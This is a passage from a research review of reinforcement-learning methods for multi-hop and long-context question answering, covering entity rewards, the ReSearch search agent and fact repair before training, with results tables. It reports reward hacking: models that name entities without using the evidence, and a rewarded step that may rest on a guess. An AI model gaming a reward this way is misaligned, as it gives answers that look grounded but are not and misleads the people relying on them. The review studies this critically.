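| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 81.9 |

Nearly all of the 4B model's improvement came from rewarding entities, and the choice of distractors mattered less. The model averaged 55.7 with the entity reward and randomly chosen distractors, which was higher than its average with an answer-only reward and the hardest distractors.

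The gains for the other two models are small, and so are all three gains on FRAMES. The researchers ran FRAMES only once per model and reported the best version saved during training, which can make small gains look larger. FRAMES is also a weak test of reading, because current models can answer most of it without the full evidence.

Lin and colleagues also trained models on LoongRL's data, with less success than Xu and colleagues had. The 4B model's average didn't change, the 8B model's fell by 2.6 points and the 30B model's rose by 2.8.

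Rewarding only the final answer can still work well with suitable data. Xu and colleagues used about 14,000 examples covering retrieval, joining several pieces of evidence, and mathematics. They kept only questions that a 30B model answered correctly in one to three of four attempts. With an answer-only reward, Qwen3-4B gained 7.2 points on average across seven benchmarks. One possible reason for the difference is that models answer too few eight-hop questions correctly for an answer-only reward to work, but answer enough moderately hard ones.

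Rewarding a model for naming entities also creates a shortcut, because it can name them without using them. When Lin and colleagues gave credit for entities even if the answer was wrong, the 4B model's average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. The model earned more total reward during training but gave fewer right answers. Giving this credit only when the answer is right reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model that remembers the whole chain from Wikipedia can name every entity without reading the passages, and one that copies large parts of the text will name many of them by chance. *Copy Less, Ground More* finds that direct copying from the prompt is the main form of excessive reasoning on long texts, and links it to poor use of the evidence.

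A more direct measure is to ask the model which passages it relies on. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) does this and separately reports how much of the gold evidence and how many distractors the model keeps. Tao and colleagues' deletion test could then check whether the model's answers depend on the passages it names.

### Training a model to search

In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, but the models had to search Wikipedia for evidence. The training questions came only from MuSiQue. A model alternates between reasoning and searching, and each search returns five passages. Its reward is the F1 score of its final answer, or 0.1 if the answer is entirely wrong but the format is right. The update excludes the retrieved text, so the model learns from its own reasoning and queries.

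The table compares exact match for the trained 7B model with the best untrained method on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best untrained method (%) | ReSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 8.7 | 22.3 |
| HotpotQA | 34.4 | 43.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| Bamboogle | 24.8 | 42.4 |

(Bamboogle is a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions.)

The gains extend beyond the training dataset, but they don't show that the model became better at using the evidence it finds. It learned to search more often during training, so the gains may come from finding more of the evidence. The same uncertainty applies to PyRAG's trained answering agent.

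Two controls would separate better searching from better use of the evidence. Researchers could give the model the gold passages before and after training, with the same prompt and the same room to reason. They could also have the untrained model answer from the passages that the trained model found. If it did as well as the trained model, the whole gain would come from better searching. Chen and colleagues report neither test.

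The reward Chen and colleagues use can also reinforce unsupported steps. In one example, the question is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The first search returns a different Martín Ramírez, so the model searches again. It then identifies Pech as a member of Mexico's Labor Party and gives the correct answer, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Chen and colleagues present this as self-correction, but the abridged results they print from the second search don't mention Pech. The full results may have mentioned him, but the model would have earned the same reward by guessing that he was Mexican.

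### Learning single facts first

Reinforcement learning may work better when a model already knows the individual facts it has to combine. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, tested this with Qwen3-14B and medical questions about diabetes and gastroparesis, a disorder that slows stomach emptying. They extracted about 6,000 facts on each disease from the medical literature and fine-tuned the model on a one-hop question about each fact. They then identified the facts the model still got wrong, removed those that language-model judges found faulty, and trained it further on the rest. After nine or ten rounds, the model answered every remaining one-hop question correctly.

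Next, they applied GRPO to one-hop and two-hop questions. They rewarded right answers and, if the answer was right, reasoning that named the entities on the path. The final tests used chains of three to five facts.

Across 12 comparisons, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points without the repair stage and by 1.3 to 3.3 points after it. On one set of five-hop gastroparesis questions, it raised accuracy from 90.2% to 90.6% without repair and from 90.6% to 93.4% after repair, although repair alone had barely changed the score. The repaired model also received more rounds of training, which may explain part of its larger gain.

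In these tests, the model must answer from memory, because the prompt contains only a description of a patient and four possible answers, with no passages. The results therefore don't directly measure gold-evidence error. The test questions also build longer chains from the same collection of facts that the researchers used for training, so they don't test the model on new facts.

Similarly, a reader could be trained to answer each sub-question from the supplied passages before being rewarded for the whole chain. Meng and colleagues' results suggest this could help, since most of Gemma's errors involved a failed sub-question. LoongRL's 7B model trained on easier questions before the puzzles, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether that order mattered.
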